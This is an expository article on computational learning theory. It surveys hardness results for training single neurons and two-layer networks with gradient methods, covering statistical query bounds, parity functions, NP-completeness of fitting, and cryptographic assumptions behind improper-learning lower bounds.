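# Hardness of learning neurons and two-layer neural networks with gradient methods

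## What does it mean for a small neural network to be hard to learn?

A neural network is a function built from many copies of a simple unit called a neuron, and training a network means adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs agree with a set of examples. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have proved that this task can require an infeasible amount of computation. Much of that work concerns the smallest cases, which are a single neuron and a network with one layer of neurons between the input and the output. Each theorem shows that no algorithm in a particular class can learn a particular class of functions with reasonable resources. These theorems are called hardness results or lower bounds, and their strength depends on how "learn", "algorithm" and "resources" are defined.

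### Neurons, networks and gradient descent

A neuron receives a vector x of d numbers. It computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, usually adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed scalar function σ, called the activation function, to output σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b). The threshold activation outputs 1 when its argument z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth version of this step. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max{0, z}.

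The threshold function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a method that improves weights by following derivatives can't use it to decide how to change them. Sigmoids and ReLUs avoid this problem but can still approximate a threshold. A sigmoid neuron with very large weights is almost a threshold neuron, and the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals the threshold exactly whenever |z| ≥ 1. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) uses both facts to extend hardness results from threshold networks to the sigmoid and ReLU networks that people train in practice.

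A two-layer network combines the outputs of k neurons that all receive the same input:

f(x) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + a_k σ(⟨w_k, x⟩ + b_k).

Some versions apply one more activation to this sum. Papers also call the same object a depth-2, one-hidden-layer or even one-layer network.

Suppose now that an unknown function h, the target, produces the labels. Inputs x come from a probability distribution D, and the learner receives pairs (x, h(x)). The learner has its own family of predictors f(w, x), where w now collects all the adjustable weights. The squared loss on one example is (f(w, x) − h(x))², and its average over the distribution is the population loss:

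F(w) = E[(f(w, x) − h(x))²], with x drawn from D.

A predictor that ignores x and always outputs the mean label has a loss equal to the variance of the labels, so learning has to achieve a lower loss than that. Since D is generally unknown, we can't compute F directly. Instead, we average the same loss over m collected examples, which gives the empirical loss.

Gradient descent starts from some weights w₁, often random, and repeats the update w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F(w_t), where ∇F is the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the weights and η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from one random example or a small batch. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, calls any method "gradient-based" if it works by computing or approximating ∇F at a sequence of points, and later papers mostly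 use the term the same way.

### Examples, expressive power and computing time

A network can fail to learn a target function because it has too little data, because no setting of its weights computes the target, or because finding a good setting takes too long. Livni and colleagues distinguish these problems as sample complexity, expressiveness and training time, and neural networks seem to do well on the first two.

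For threshold networks on Boolean inputs (vectors of zeros and ones), the number of examples sufficient to determine a good predictor is modest, growing roughly in proportion to the number of connections. A two-layer network can compute every Boolean function, though some functions require exponentially many neurons. Deeper networks can be more compact, since depth proportional to T and size proportional to T² suffice to compute anything a computer can calculate in T steps. But these results concern only whether suitable weights exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, makes the same point about the transformer networks behind language models: a theorem that some parameter setting approximates a function does not guarantee that SGD will find that setting.

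The hardness results concern only computing time. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the input dimension d and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. This convention is crude, but polynomial and exponential running times do differ greatly. At d = 100, d³ is a million steps and 2^d is about 10³⁰. The standard formal goal, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning: the learner must efficiently output a predictor that, with high probability over the random examples, has error at most ε. A class that is hard in this sense may well be one where a few thousand examples determine the answer but no fast algorithm can find it. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) calls this situation a computational-statistical gap and treats it as common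 in high-dimensional problems.

### The terms of a hardness theorem

Two theorems can both show that two-layer networks are hard to learn but differ greatly in strength, depending on what they assume about labels, outputs, inputs and algorithms.

In the realizable setting, some function in the class produces the labels exactly. In the agnostic setting, the labels may be anything, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class. An agnostic learner can always handle realizable data, so hardness in the realizable setting implies agnostic hardness, as Livni and colleagues note, but the converse fails. The difference matters even for one neuron. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) lists the single ReLU among the cases that have a polynomial-time learner. For agnostic labels, *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer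 Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) lists several hardness results for ReLUs, even on Gaussian inputs. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses "realizable" slightly differently, for the case where the learner's own family of predictors contains every possible target.

Proper learning requires the learner to return a function from the target class, such as a network with exactly k neurons. Improper learning allows any predictor that is quick to evaluate, which can make a hard problem easy. For example, a two-layer network with activation z² computes a quadratic polynomial in x, however many neurons it has. A learner can therefore treat each product x_i x_j as a separate input and fit roughly d² coefficients by linear regression. The resulting polynomial predicts as well as a network of this form. Many early hardness proofs covered only proper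 learning, so they left open whether training a larger or differently shaped network would avoid the difficulty. Hardness bounds for improper learning, also called representation-independent bounds, apply to those networks too.

A distribution-free learner must succeed on every input distribution D. To rule out such a learner, a prover needs only one distribution on which it fails, and may construct that distribution for the purpose. A distribution-specific hardness result applies to a distribution fixed in advance, typically the standard Gaussian, so it is much harder to dismiss as an artefact of a contrived distribution.

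A lower bound on learning is therefore strongest when it holds for realizable labels, improper learners and a single natural input distribution. Its strength also depends on which algorithms it covers, and researchers have had to accept a tradeoff there.

Nobody knows how to prove, without unproven assumptions, that every fast algorithm fails on these problems. Bounds that cover all algorithms therefore assume that some other problem, often from cryptography, is intractable, and show that a fast learner would solve it. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard construction, in which the training inputs are encrypted messages and a simple network supplies the labels, so that learning the network means breaking the code. The paper also explains that such assumptions are hard to avoid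 because SGD on a specially constructed network can simulate any polynomial-time learner. An unconditional bound even on SGD alone would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

The alternative is to restrict the algorithms and drop the assumption. One can then prove unconditionally that every method of a certain type fails, though a method of another type might succeed. Chen and colleagues proved both kinds of bound for ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs. Their unconditional theorem rules out nearly every method with a known guarantee for learning networks, but it does not cover techniques based on integer lattices, which had recently solved some similar problems. Their conditional theorem covers those techniques too, but relies on an assumption about a cryptographic problem called Learning with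 Rounding.

### Statistical queries

Most unconditional bounds apply to a restricted family of algorithms called statistical query (SQ) algorithms. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced this family for a different purpose, to design learners that tolerate mislabelled examples. An SQ algorithm learns by querying an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about averages, and cannot examine individual examples.

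A query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ > 0. The oracle may return any number v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, h(x))]| ≤ τ.

A learner using statistical queries (SQ) might, for instance, ask for the average of the label times the third coordinate of x, to within a tolerance of τ = 0.01. An SQ algorithm is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, each quick to evaluate, and 1/τ is at most polynomial.

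That last condition matters because more precise answers require more examples. By a standard concentration bound, averaging q over about 1/τ² random examples gives an answer within τ of the truth, up to a logarithmic factor given in Reyzin's *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). A tolerance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 10,000 examples. If a query's dependence on the target has size 2⁻⁵⁰, detecting it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ examples. The oracle may answer zero whenever the true average lies within τ of zero. A class of targets is hard in this model when that uninformative answer is valid for too many of them at once.

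An SQ lower bound gives a minimum number of queries. The learner may do unlimited computation between queries, so the obstacle is a lack of information, and the bound can be unconditional, meaning that it doesn't rely on assuming some problem is intractable. Song and colleagues use a variant oracle, VSTAT(t), whose permitted error matches the sampling error of t random examples, which allows a more direct comparison with a training batch of size t.

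A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm may ask only about averages of the form E[y · g(x)], the label times a function of the input. Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman defined this restriction in 2002. When labels take only the values ±1 and the input distribution is known, it costs nothing, because any query then splits as

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½y[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first bracket does not involve the label, so the learner can compute its average without a query, and the second is correlational. The identity fails for real-valued labels because a general query can then involve y² or cos(y), or test whether y lies in a narrow interval, and there may be no combination of correlational queries that reproduces it. Chen and colleagues stress that the gap between the two models is large for real-valued targets. A bound against all SQ algorithms also applies to CSQ algorithms,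 but a CSQ bound does not rule out other SQ algorithms.

CSQ bounds matter anyway, because gradient descent on the squared loss lives inside the smaller model. Goel and colleagues give the calculation. Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights w yields

∇E[(f(w, x) − y)²] = 2E[f(w, x)∇f(w, x)] − 2E[y∇f(w, x)].

The first term contains no label, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it without knowing the target. All of the gradient's information about the target is in the second term, each coordinate of which is the average of y times a function of x. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives this term for the weights w_j of one neuron in a two-layer ReLU network as the average of y times −2a_j x over the inputs on which the neuron is active. One step of gradient descent thus amounts to one correlational query per weight. If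 all those queries return the same answers for every target in a class, gradient descent follows the same path for all of them.

This reasoning applies to the averaged gradient, with an error that may take the worst possible value within the tolerance. In SGD, the errors are random. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) notes this difference when it converts the tolerance τ into a sample size using the rule of thumb τ ≈ 1/√n for n examples. Goel and colleagues also observe that SGD is not, strictly speaking, a statistical query algorithm, because it handles training points individually.

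### Parity functions

The standard example of a class that is easy for some algorithms and impossible for SQ algorithms is the class of parity functions. Fix a hidden vector v of d zeros and ones. On Boolean inputs the parity function is

χ_v(x) = (−1)^⟨v, x⟩.

The vector v marks a subset of the coordinates, and the label is +1 if the number of ones among the marked coordinates of x is even and −1 if it is odd. With d = 4 and v = (1, 0, 1, 1), the input (1, 1, 1, 0) has two ones in marked positions, so its label is +1. Changing any one marked coordinate flips the label. There are 2^d parity functions, one for each v.

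A learner can find v quickly if every example is labeled correctly. Each label reveals whether ⟨v, x⟩ is even or odd, which gives a linear equation for v in arithmetic modulo 2. Once the examples supply d independent equations, Gaussian elimination recovers v exactly. Kearns proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can do the same. Elimination combines individual equations exactly, but an SQ algorithm receives only approximate averages. Elimination also fails when a fraction of the labels are wrong. According to *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, the brute-force method still needs only a number of examples proportional to d in that case, but it has to search through all 2^d candidates.

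Parities are relevant to neural networks because small networks can compute them. The label (−1)^⟨v, x⟩ depends only on the count ⟨v, x⟩, a whole number between 0 and d, and alternates as the count increases. A piecewise linear function through these alternating values has at most d − 1 corners, and a sum of ReLUs can represent it with about one neuron per corner. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives an explicit two-layer construction whose width is also proportional to d. A single neuron is enough if its activation can oscillate, since (−1)^⟨v, x⟩ equals cos(π⟨v, x⟩) for whole-number counts.

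### Which paper proved what

A 2014 paper by Livni and colleagues proves a distribution-free hardness result for Boolean inputs, realizable labels and improper learners. Under a complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm learns two-layer threshold networks on every input distribution, even when the number of hidden neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with the input dimension d. The same holds for sigmoid and ReLU networks if the weights into each neuron may have total size proportional to d. The hardness follows from earlier results on intersections of halfspaces, which these networks can express. The paper gives no bound for Gaussian or other natural inputs, and half of it consists of algorithms and positive results.

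Shamir introduced distribution-specific hardness in 2016 (journal version, Shamir 2018). He divides a learning problem into its input distribution and its target, and asks whether good behaviour of one of them is enough to make learning tractable. For the target, he shows that almost any fixed small ReLU network, even one with random weights, has some input distribution on which a broad class of algorithms fails, under the same kind of assumption as the 2014 results. For the input distribution, he fixes a smooth one such as a Gaussian and takes targets that are periodic functions of ⟨w, x⟩. Gradient-based methods fail on these targets whatever network they train, and this result requires no complexity assumption. It is the distribution-specific theorem in the strict sense, but it is narrower than the 2014 bound in one respect, because it applies only to methods that use gradients.

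Both papers start from the fact that practitioners trained networks every day with SGD even though the theorems on learnability were overwhelmingly negative. Livni and colleagues looked for the explanation in how practitioners train networks: they replace the threshold with other activations, use networks larger than the task needs, and penalise large weights. Shamir looked for it in the data, because the known hardness proofs relied on carefully built distributions that resemble no real dataset.

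Researchers are still trying to explain the discrepancy. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) restates it using parities as the test case. Neural networks can express parities perfectly, but gradient descent cannot learn them efficiently, so any explanation of successful training that applies equally to every target must contain an error. A correct explanation has to identify a property that practical targets have and parities lack.

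## Why is training a two-layer network hard in the worst case?

Even fitting a network to its training examples can be hard. J. Stephen Judd showed in 1987 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has any setting of the weights that reproduces all the labels in a list of examples. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. But Judd's networks had irregular connections, and their number of hidden neurons grew with the number of inputs. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold neurons. Two hidden neurons receive the same d binary inputs, and an output neuron combines them.

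### Fitting a training set

Blum and Rivest start from set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given d items and a list of subsets, the task is to divide the items into two groups so that no subset lies wholly inside one group. They turn each item into a negative example with a 1 in its position and 0s elsewhere, and each subset into a positive example with 1s at its members. The origin is also a positive example. For three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the positive examples are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

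Putting item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other splits both subsets. This division translates into two halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a plane, the set that a threshold neuron picks out:

h₁(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + ½ > 0

h₂(x) = −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + ½ > 0.

In each group's halfspace, the items in the group have weight −1 and the rest have weight d. The first halfspace excludes the negative point of item 2, the second excludes the negative points of items 1 and 3, and both contain every positive point.

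Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a valid division of the items. Six extra points in three extra dimensions force the output neuron to behave as an AND, so the two halfspaces both contain all the positive points, and each negative point lies outside at least one of them. Assign each item to a halfspace that excludes its point. If every item in a subset were assigned to the same halfspace, that halfspace would also exclude the sum of their points, which is impossible because the sum is a positive example.

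Settling for an approximate fit does not help much. Judd's problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to be right on two-thirds of the examples, and Livni and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Bartlett and Shai Ben-David that finding weights with close to the smallest possible training error is also infeasible. Even a single threshold neuron is hard to fit when the labels contain errors. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2009 result by Guruswami and Raghavendra that when some halfspace misclassifies only a small fraction ε of the examples, finding one whose error is at most ½ − ε is NP-hard. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly, linear programming can find one quickly.

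Fitting data exactly appears to be even harder when the network's outputs are real-valued. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, consists of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training two-layer networks with specially chosen connections is among the hardest problems in this class, even if the activation is the identity. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks. Just two inputs and two outputs are enough for hardness when the number of hidden neurons can grow. If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, some training sets have an exact fit with no short,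 quickly checkable description. According to the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), whether an exact fit exists might not even be decidable for activations that involve exponentials, such as the sigmoid.

### Why a different predictor might escape

These results all concern proper learning, because the question is always whether a particular network fits the data. Blum and Rivest give an example where a different predictor avoids this hardness. In their example, the output neuron computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the two hidden neurons, and training the network is again NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But the XOR of two halfspaces depends only on the sign of the quadratic polynomial h₁(x)h₂(x). A single threshold neuron that receives the d inputs and all their pairwise products can therefore classify any data that the XOR network can,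 and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. This neuron also fits some training sets that no XOR network fits, so finding weights for it doesn't show whether an XOR network fits the data.

Nobody has found a comparable trick for AND. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) reports that proper learning of an intersection of two halfspaces is NP-hard, even if the learner may return an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces. For improper learning under arbitrary input distributions, it reports that researchers have found neither a polynomial-time algorithm for two halfspaces nor any evidence that none exists. Low-degree polynomials, which work for XOR, aren't enough on their own, because some intersections of two halfspaces on Boolean inputs require a polynomial whose degree is at least proportional to d.

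The NP-hardness proofs also seem hard to extend to improper learners. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) points to known barriers which suggest that proving such a theorem from P ≠ NP alone would require a dramatic advance in complexity theory. Hardness results for improper learners therefore assume more than P ≠ NP, and they concern intersections of more than two halfspaces.

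### From halfspaces to ReLU and sigmoid networks

Livni and colleagues transfer that hardness to networks. Give each of k hidden threshold neurons one halfspace, so that Tᵢ(x) is 1 when hᵢ(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Then let the output neuron apply a threshold to

T₁(x) + … + T_k(x) − k + ½.

This sum is ½ when x lies in all k halfspaces and at most −½ otherwise, so the network computes their intersection. An algorithm that learns all such networks would therefore also learn all intersections of k halfspaces, whatever kind of predictor it returns.

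The step from thresholds to ReLUs uses the fact that the inputs are Boolean. If a halfspace has integer weights and an offset that ends in one half, hᵢ(x) never comes closer to zero than ½. The difference

max{0, 2hᵢ(x)} − max{0, 2hᵢ(x) − 1}

is then exactly 1 inside the halfspace and exactly 0 outside it. Two ReLUs replace each threshold neuron, and the output

f(x) = 2(T₁(x) + … + T_k(x)) − 2k + 1

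equals 1 in the intersection and is at most −1 elsewhere. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix gives zero inside the intersection, so the offset here differs slightly.)

The two halfspaces from the set-splitting example satisfy this condition. The first becomes max{0, 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 6x₃ + 1} − max{0, 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 6x₃}. At (1, 1, 0) this is 5 − 4 = 1, and at (0, 1, 0) it is 0 − 0 = 0. On all eight inputs, the four-ReLU network gives:

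| x | h₁(x) | h₂(x) | T₁ | T₂ | f(x) = 2(T₁ + T₂) − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 6.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A sigmoid neuron only approximates the threshold, so the construction multiplies hᵢ(x) by a constant C to make the step steeper. For two halfspaces, C = 4 is enough. Each neuron then outputs at least 0.88 inside its halfspace and at most 0.12 outside, so the two outputs add up to at least 1.76 in the intersection and at most 1.12 elsewhere. The errors add up as the number of halfspaces k increases, so C has to grow roughly as 2 ln(3k).

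Livni and colleagues use these constructions to prove two corollaries on hardness. Corollary 1 covers threshold networks of depth two or more with ω(1) neurons, meaning any number that grows with d. Corollary 2 covers sigmoid and ReLU networks of the same size, provided that the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias can add up to L = Ω(d), meaning at least proportional to d. The label in Corollary 2 is the sign of the network's output f(x), and every example satisfies a margin condition, |f(x)| ≥ 1, so the hardness doesn't come from inputs too close to the decision boundary. Every input in the table meets this condition.

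### Where the hardness of halfspaces comes from

The earliest hardness proof for improper learners is in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, by Klivans and Sherstov. It uses lattices, where a lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors. The unique shortest vector problem is to find a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, given that every lattice vector not parallel to it is longer by a factor of at least about n^1.5. They proved that a polynomial-time learner for intersections of d^ε halfspaces, for any constant ε > 0, could be used to solve this problem in polynomial time.

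As in other cryptographic hardness proofs, the training inputs are encrypted messages. The encryption scheme, by Oded Regev, is secure if the lattice problem is hard. Anyone can generate labelled examples with its public key, so a predictor that did slightly better than guessing on new messages would break the scheme. Decryption is simple. The encrypted message is a whole number W, the private key supplies a number A, and the hidden bit is 0 if AW is within ¼ of a whole number and 1 otherwise.

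This rule is too complicated for an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces, because it contains a parity function as a special case. Klivans and Sherstov get around this through the input distribution. An intersection of quadratic inequalities can carry out the decryption, and a quadratic inequality turns into a halfspace if the input also lists the products of pairs of bits. So the hard inputs are long vectors whose coordinates are tied together by multiplication, a tiny and highly structured part of the Boolean cube. In the lattice argument's favour, it needs only worst-case hardness. Solving a noticeable fraction of random instances of these lattice problems is as hard as solving all of them. (Lattice assumptions also matter for neurons with periodic activations.)

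Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz start instead from logical formulas. A K-SAT formula on n true-or-false variables is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of K variables to have a specified value. A random formula with many more clauses than variables is almost certainly unsatisfiable. An algorithm refutes random formulas if it outputs "unsatisfiable" for most of them and never does so for a satisfiable one. Refutation gets easier as the number of clauses grows. The random K-SAT assumption is that, for every exponent c, there is a clause length K at which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random formulas with n^c clauses.

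The proof turns a formula into a training set. Each clause becomes an input, and the target is an unknown assignment of values to the variables, which labels a clause 1 if the assignment satisfies that clause. If the formula is satisfiable, some target fits a sample in which every label is 1. But a predictor that always outputs 1 also fits that sample, so the proof needs examples labeled 0. It groups the clauses into bundles of q, each labeled 1, which means that all q clauses must be satisfied. It then replaces about half the bundles with random ones labeled 0, which means that at least one clause must be unsatisfied. A given assignment violates one of these replacements with probability (1 − 2^−K)^q, which is less than two in a million for K = 3 and q = 100. So with high probability, a satisfiable formula still produces a sample that some target fits perfectly.

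A random formula produces random labels, unrelated to the inputs. An efficient learner reads only polynomially many bits, which limits how many different predictors it can return, and on a large enough sample none of them will fit the labels well. One could therefore refute random formulas by running the learner and checking its error on the sample. Each clause is a halfspace under a suitable encoding, so a bundle of q clauses is an intersection of q halfspaces. The violation probability has to stay negligible over polynomially many bundles, so q must grow faster than log n. Hence the theorem covers intersections of ω(log d) halfspaces, meaning any number that grows faster than log d. For these, an efficient learner cannot achieve even an error of ½ − 1/d^c for any constant c, so it can do essentially no better than guess. Shamir later used the hardness of halfspace intersections in his theorem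 about fixed ReLU networks.

### How the assumptions have fared

Neither of these theorems covers networks with ω(1) neurons, as Corollaries 1 and 2 do. For those corollaries, Livni and colleagues relied on *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013), which made a much bolder assumption about random constraints of many kinds, most of them never studied before. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, gave an algorithm that shows the assumption is false, even for the specific constraints behind the hardness results. The assumption implied that the number of constraints needed for refutation would eventually exceed any fixed power of n as the constraints in a certain family became more complicated. Their algorithm needs only about n² constraints for every member of that family past the first few. Daniely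 (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, acknowledged that the assumption was false and described it as rather speculative.

The original proof of the two corollaries therefore no longer works. Versions with more hidden neurons still hold, with ω(log d) neurons under the random K-SAT assumption or d^ε under the lattice assumption. The weight bound L = Ω(d) also still holds for ReLUs, because each halfspace in the K-SAT proof only checks whether at least one of several bits has the right value, which weights of ±1 are enough to do.

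Later work has brought the number of neurons back down under a different assumption. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, recover hardness for any growing number of halfspaces, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, note that one concrete candidate has withstood all known attacks, but Tiegel considers the assumption less standard than the lattice one.

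Tiegel's own theorem covers ω(log log d) halfspaces, assuming the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer. In his construction, the inputs look Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where positive and negative examples sit in alternating bands. He also proves unconditionally that an SQ algorithm for k halfspaces needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(k)). These instances can't give a much stronger bound, because a polynomial of degree proportional to k separates the bands, and linear programming finds it in time d^O(k).

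Results from 2025 and 2026 have not broken either of the two main assumptions. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), describes the random K-SAT assumption as considerably weaker and more standard than the one that failed. The closest result to an attack is *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, October 2026), which disproves a quantum counterpart of Uriel Feige's earlier 3-SAT hypothesis, on which the K-SAT assumption was modeled. Their algorithm needs only a constant number of constraints per variable, but it relies on quantum constraints not commuting, and ordinary clauses do commute. For ordinary random 3-SAT, the known polynomial-time methods for this strong form of refutation still need about n^1.5 clauses for n variables. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*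 (2026) builds on an even stronger version of random K-SAT hardness and says that refuting that version would be a breakthrough in SAT algorithms.

Some of the evidence for the K-SAT assumption has since become less convincing. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz cited proofs that particular families of refutation algorithms fail, including a powerful family of convex relaxations now usually called sum-of-squares. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) reports that a recent algorithm for noisy parities beats the known sum-of-squares bounds. Parities have an algebraic structure that K-SAT clauses don't obviously share, so this is a reason to trust such bounds a little less, but not to expect the K-SAT assumption to be false. For lattice problems, Tiegel's journal version of April 2026 still describes every known algorithm, classical or quantum, as taking exponential time.

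### What changing the activation gains and costs

Livni and colleagues' simplest positive result is that a two-layer network is easy to fit to its training data when it has at least as many hidden neurons as there are training examples. If the hidden weights are random and fixed, the non-linear activation generally makes the examples' vectors of hidden outputs linearly independent. Convex optimisation can then find output weights that reproduce any set of labels. This removes the obstacle that Blum and Rivest found, but the network fits random labels as easily as real ones, and Livni and colleagues expect it to overfit. In their experiment, fewer extra neurons also helped. They labelled random 150-dimensional inputs with a random network of 60 ReLUs, and SGD converged much faster when the trained network had two, four or eight times as many hidden neurons as the labelling network.

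Replacing the threshold with the square z² makes a bigger difference. Linear regression on products of inputs works for one hidden layer of squares, and it extends to deeper networks. Each layer at most doubles the degree, so about d^(2^t) products are enough at depth t. For constant depth this takes polynomial time on any input distribution, though the polynomial can be enormous. With d = 100, there are about 10⁴ coefficients at degree 2 and about 10¹⁶ at degree 8.

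Livni and colleagues also give a practical method for networks with a single hidden layer of neurons that square their input. It adds one neuron at a time, takes that neuron's weights from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the current errors, and then refits the output weights. To come within ε of the best network with k neurons, it needs a number of neurons proportional to k²/ε, regardless of d. They tested it on detecting pedestrians in image patches, with 100,000 training examples and 40 neurons. It ran much faster than SGD and had a slightly lower error, and the square activation did slightly better than the ReLU.

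The cost of squaring is that a shallow network can no longer imitate a threshold. Depth restores this ability, because squares can produce products:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

Products can implement logic gates, so deep networks of squares can carry out any efficient computation. They can also approximate sigmoid networks, and once the depth is of order log d, the approximation is accurate enough for the hardness in Corollary 2 to apply to them too. Networks of squares are therefore easy to learn when they are shallow enough to express only low-degree polynomials, but this guarantee no longer holds once they are deep enough to express intersections of many halfspaces.

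With the sigmoid, the size of the weights plays the role that depth plays for squares. A sigmoid neuron with small weights is a gentle curve that a low-degree polynomial follows closely, and larger weights make a steeper step that requires a higher degree. For two-layer sigmoid networks that meet the margin condition, Livni and colleagues obtain a running time polynomial in 1/ε and in

d^(4L ln(11L² + 1)).

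This bound is polynomial in d for any constant L, but the exponent is already about 55 at L = 3. If L grows in proportion to d, the bound becomes worse than exponential, as expected from Corollary 2.

Zhang and colleagues extended the positive result to deeper sigmoid networks with constant weight norms, using an algorithm that returns an ordinary neural network. If a network of this kind separates the data with margin γ, their method learns in time polynomial in d and 1/ε but exponential in 1/γ. They also show, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in all three quantities. In an experiment on noisy parities of five inputs, their method succeeded with 50 hidden neurons, while standard gradient training did no better than guessing.

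There is no comparable guarantee for ReLUs. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks*, described sums of one hidden layer of sigmoids, on inputs of unit length, as the broadest class then known to be learnable in fully polynomial time without further assumptions. To include ReLUs, they assume that the i-th largest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training inputs shrinks quickly as i grows. For ℓ hidden neurons that feed an output neuron of the same type, the eigenvalues must fall like i^(−ℓ/ε) with ReLUs but only like i^(−√ℓ log(√ℓ/ε)) with sigmoids, where ε is the error. Ignoring constants, four hidden neurons and an error of 0.1 give exponents of −40 and about −6. ReLUs require faster decay because their sharp corner is much harder to approximate with polynomials than the smooth curve of a sigmoid.

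## Are networks with ordinary-looking weights easier to learn?

Shamir gives evidence that no mild condition on the weights would make two-layer networks learnable on every input distribution. The hardness proofs for intersections of halfspaces leave this question open, because the target network's weights in those proofs encode the solution of a logical formula or a decryption key, and nobody expects a practical network to have such weights. Shamir instead fixes the target's weights in advance and lets only the inputs vary.

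His target is a sum of k ReLUs without biases, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

h(W\*ᵀx) = clip(max{0, ⟨w₁\*, x⟩} + … + max{0, ⟨w_k\*, x⟩}).

The columns of the d × k matrix W\* are the weight vectors, so the entries of W\*ᵀx are the k weighted sums. Two more ReLUs can compute the clipping, since clip(z) = max{0, z} − max{0, z − 1}. The main condition on W\* is that its columns are linearly independent, which holds with probability 1 for Gaussian columns when k ≤ d.

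### Algorithms that ignore the coordinate system

No hardness theorem about a single fixed target can cover every algorithm, because one algorithm ignores the data and returns that target. Restricting the theorem to gradient methods doesn't exclude such algorithms, since SGD on a specially built network can simulate any efficient learner.

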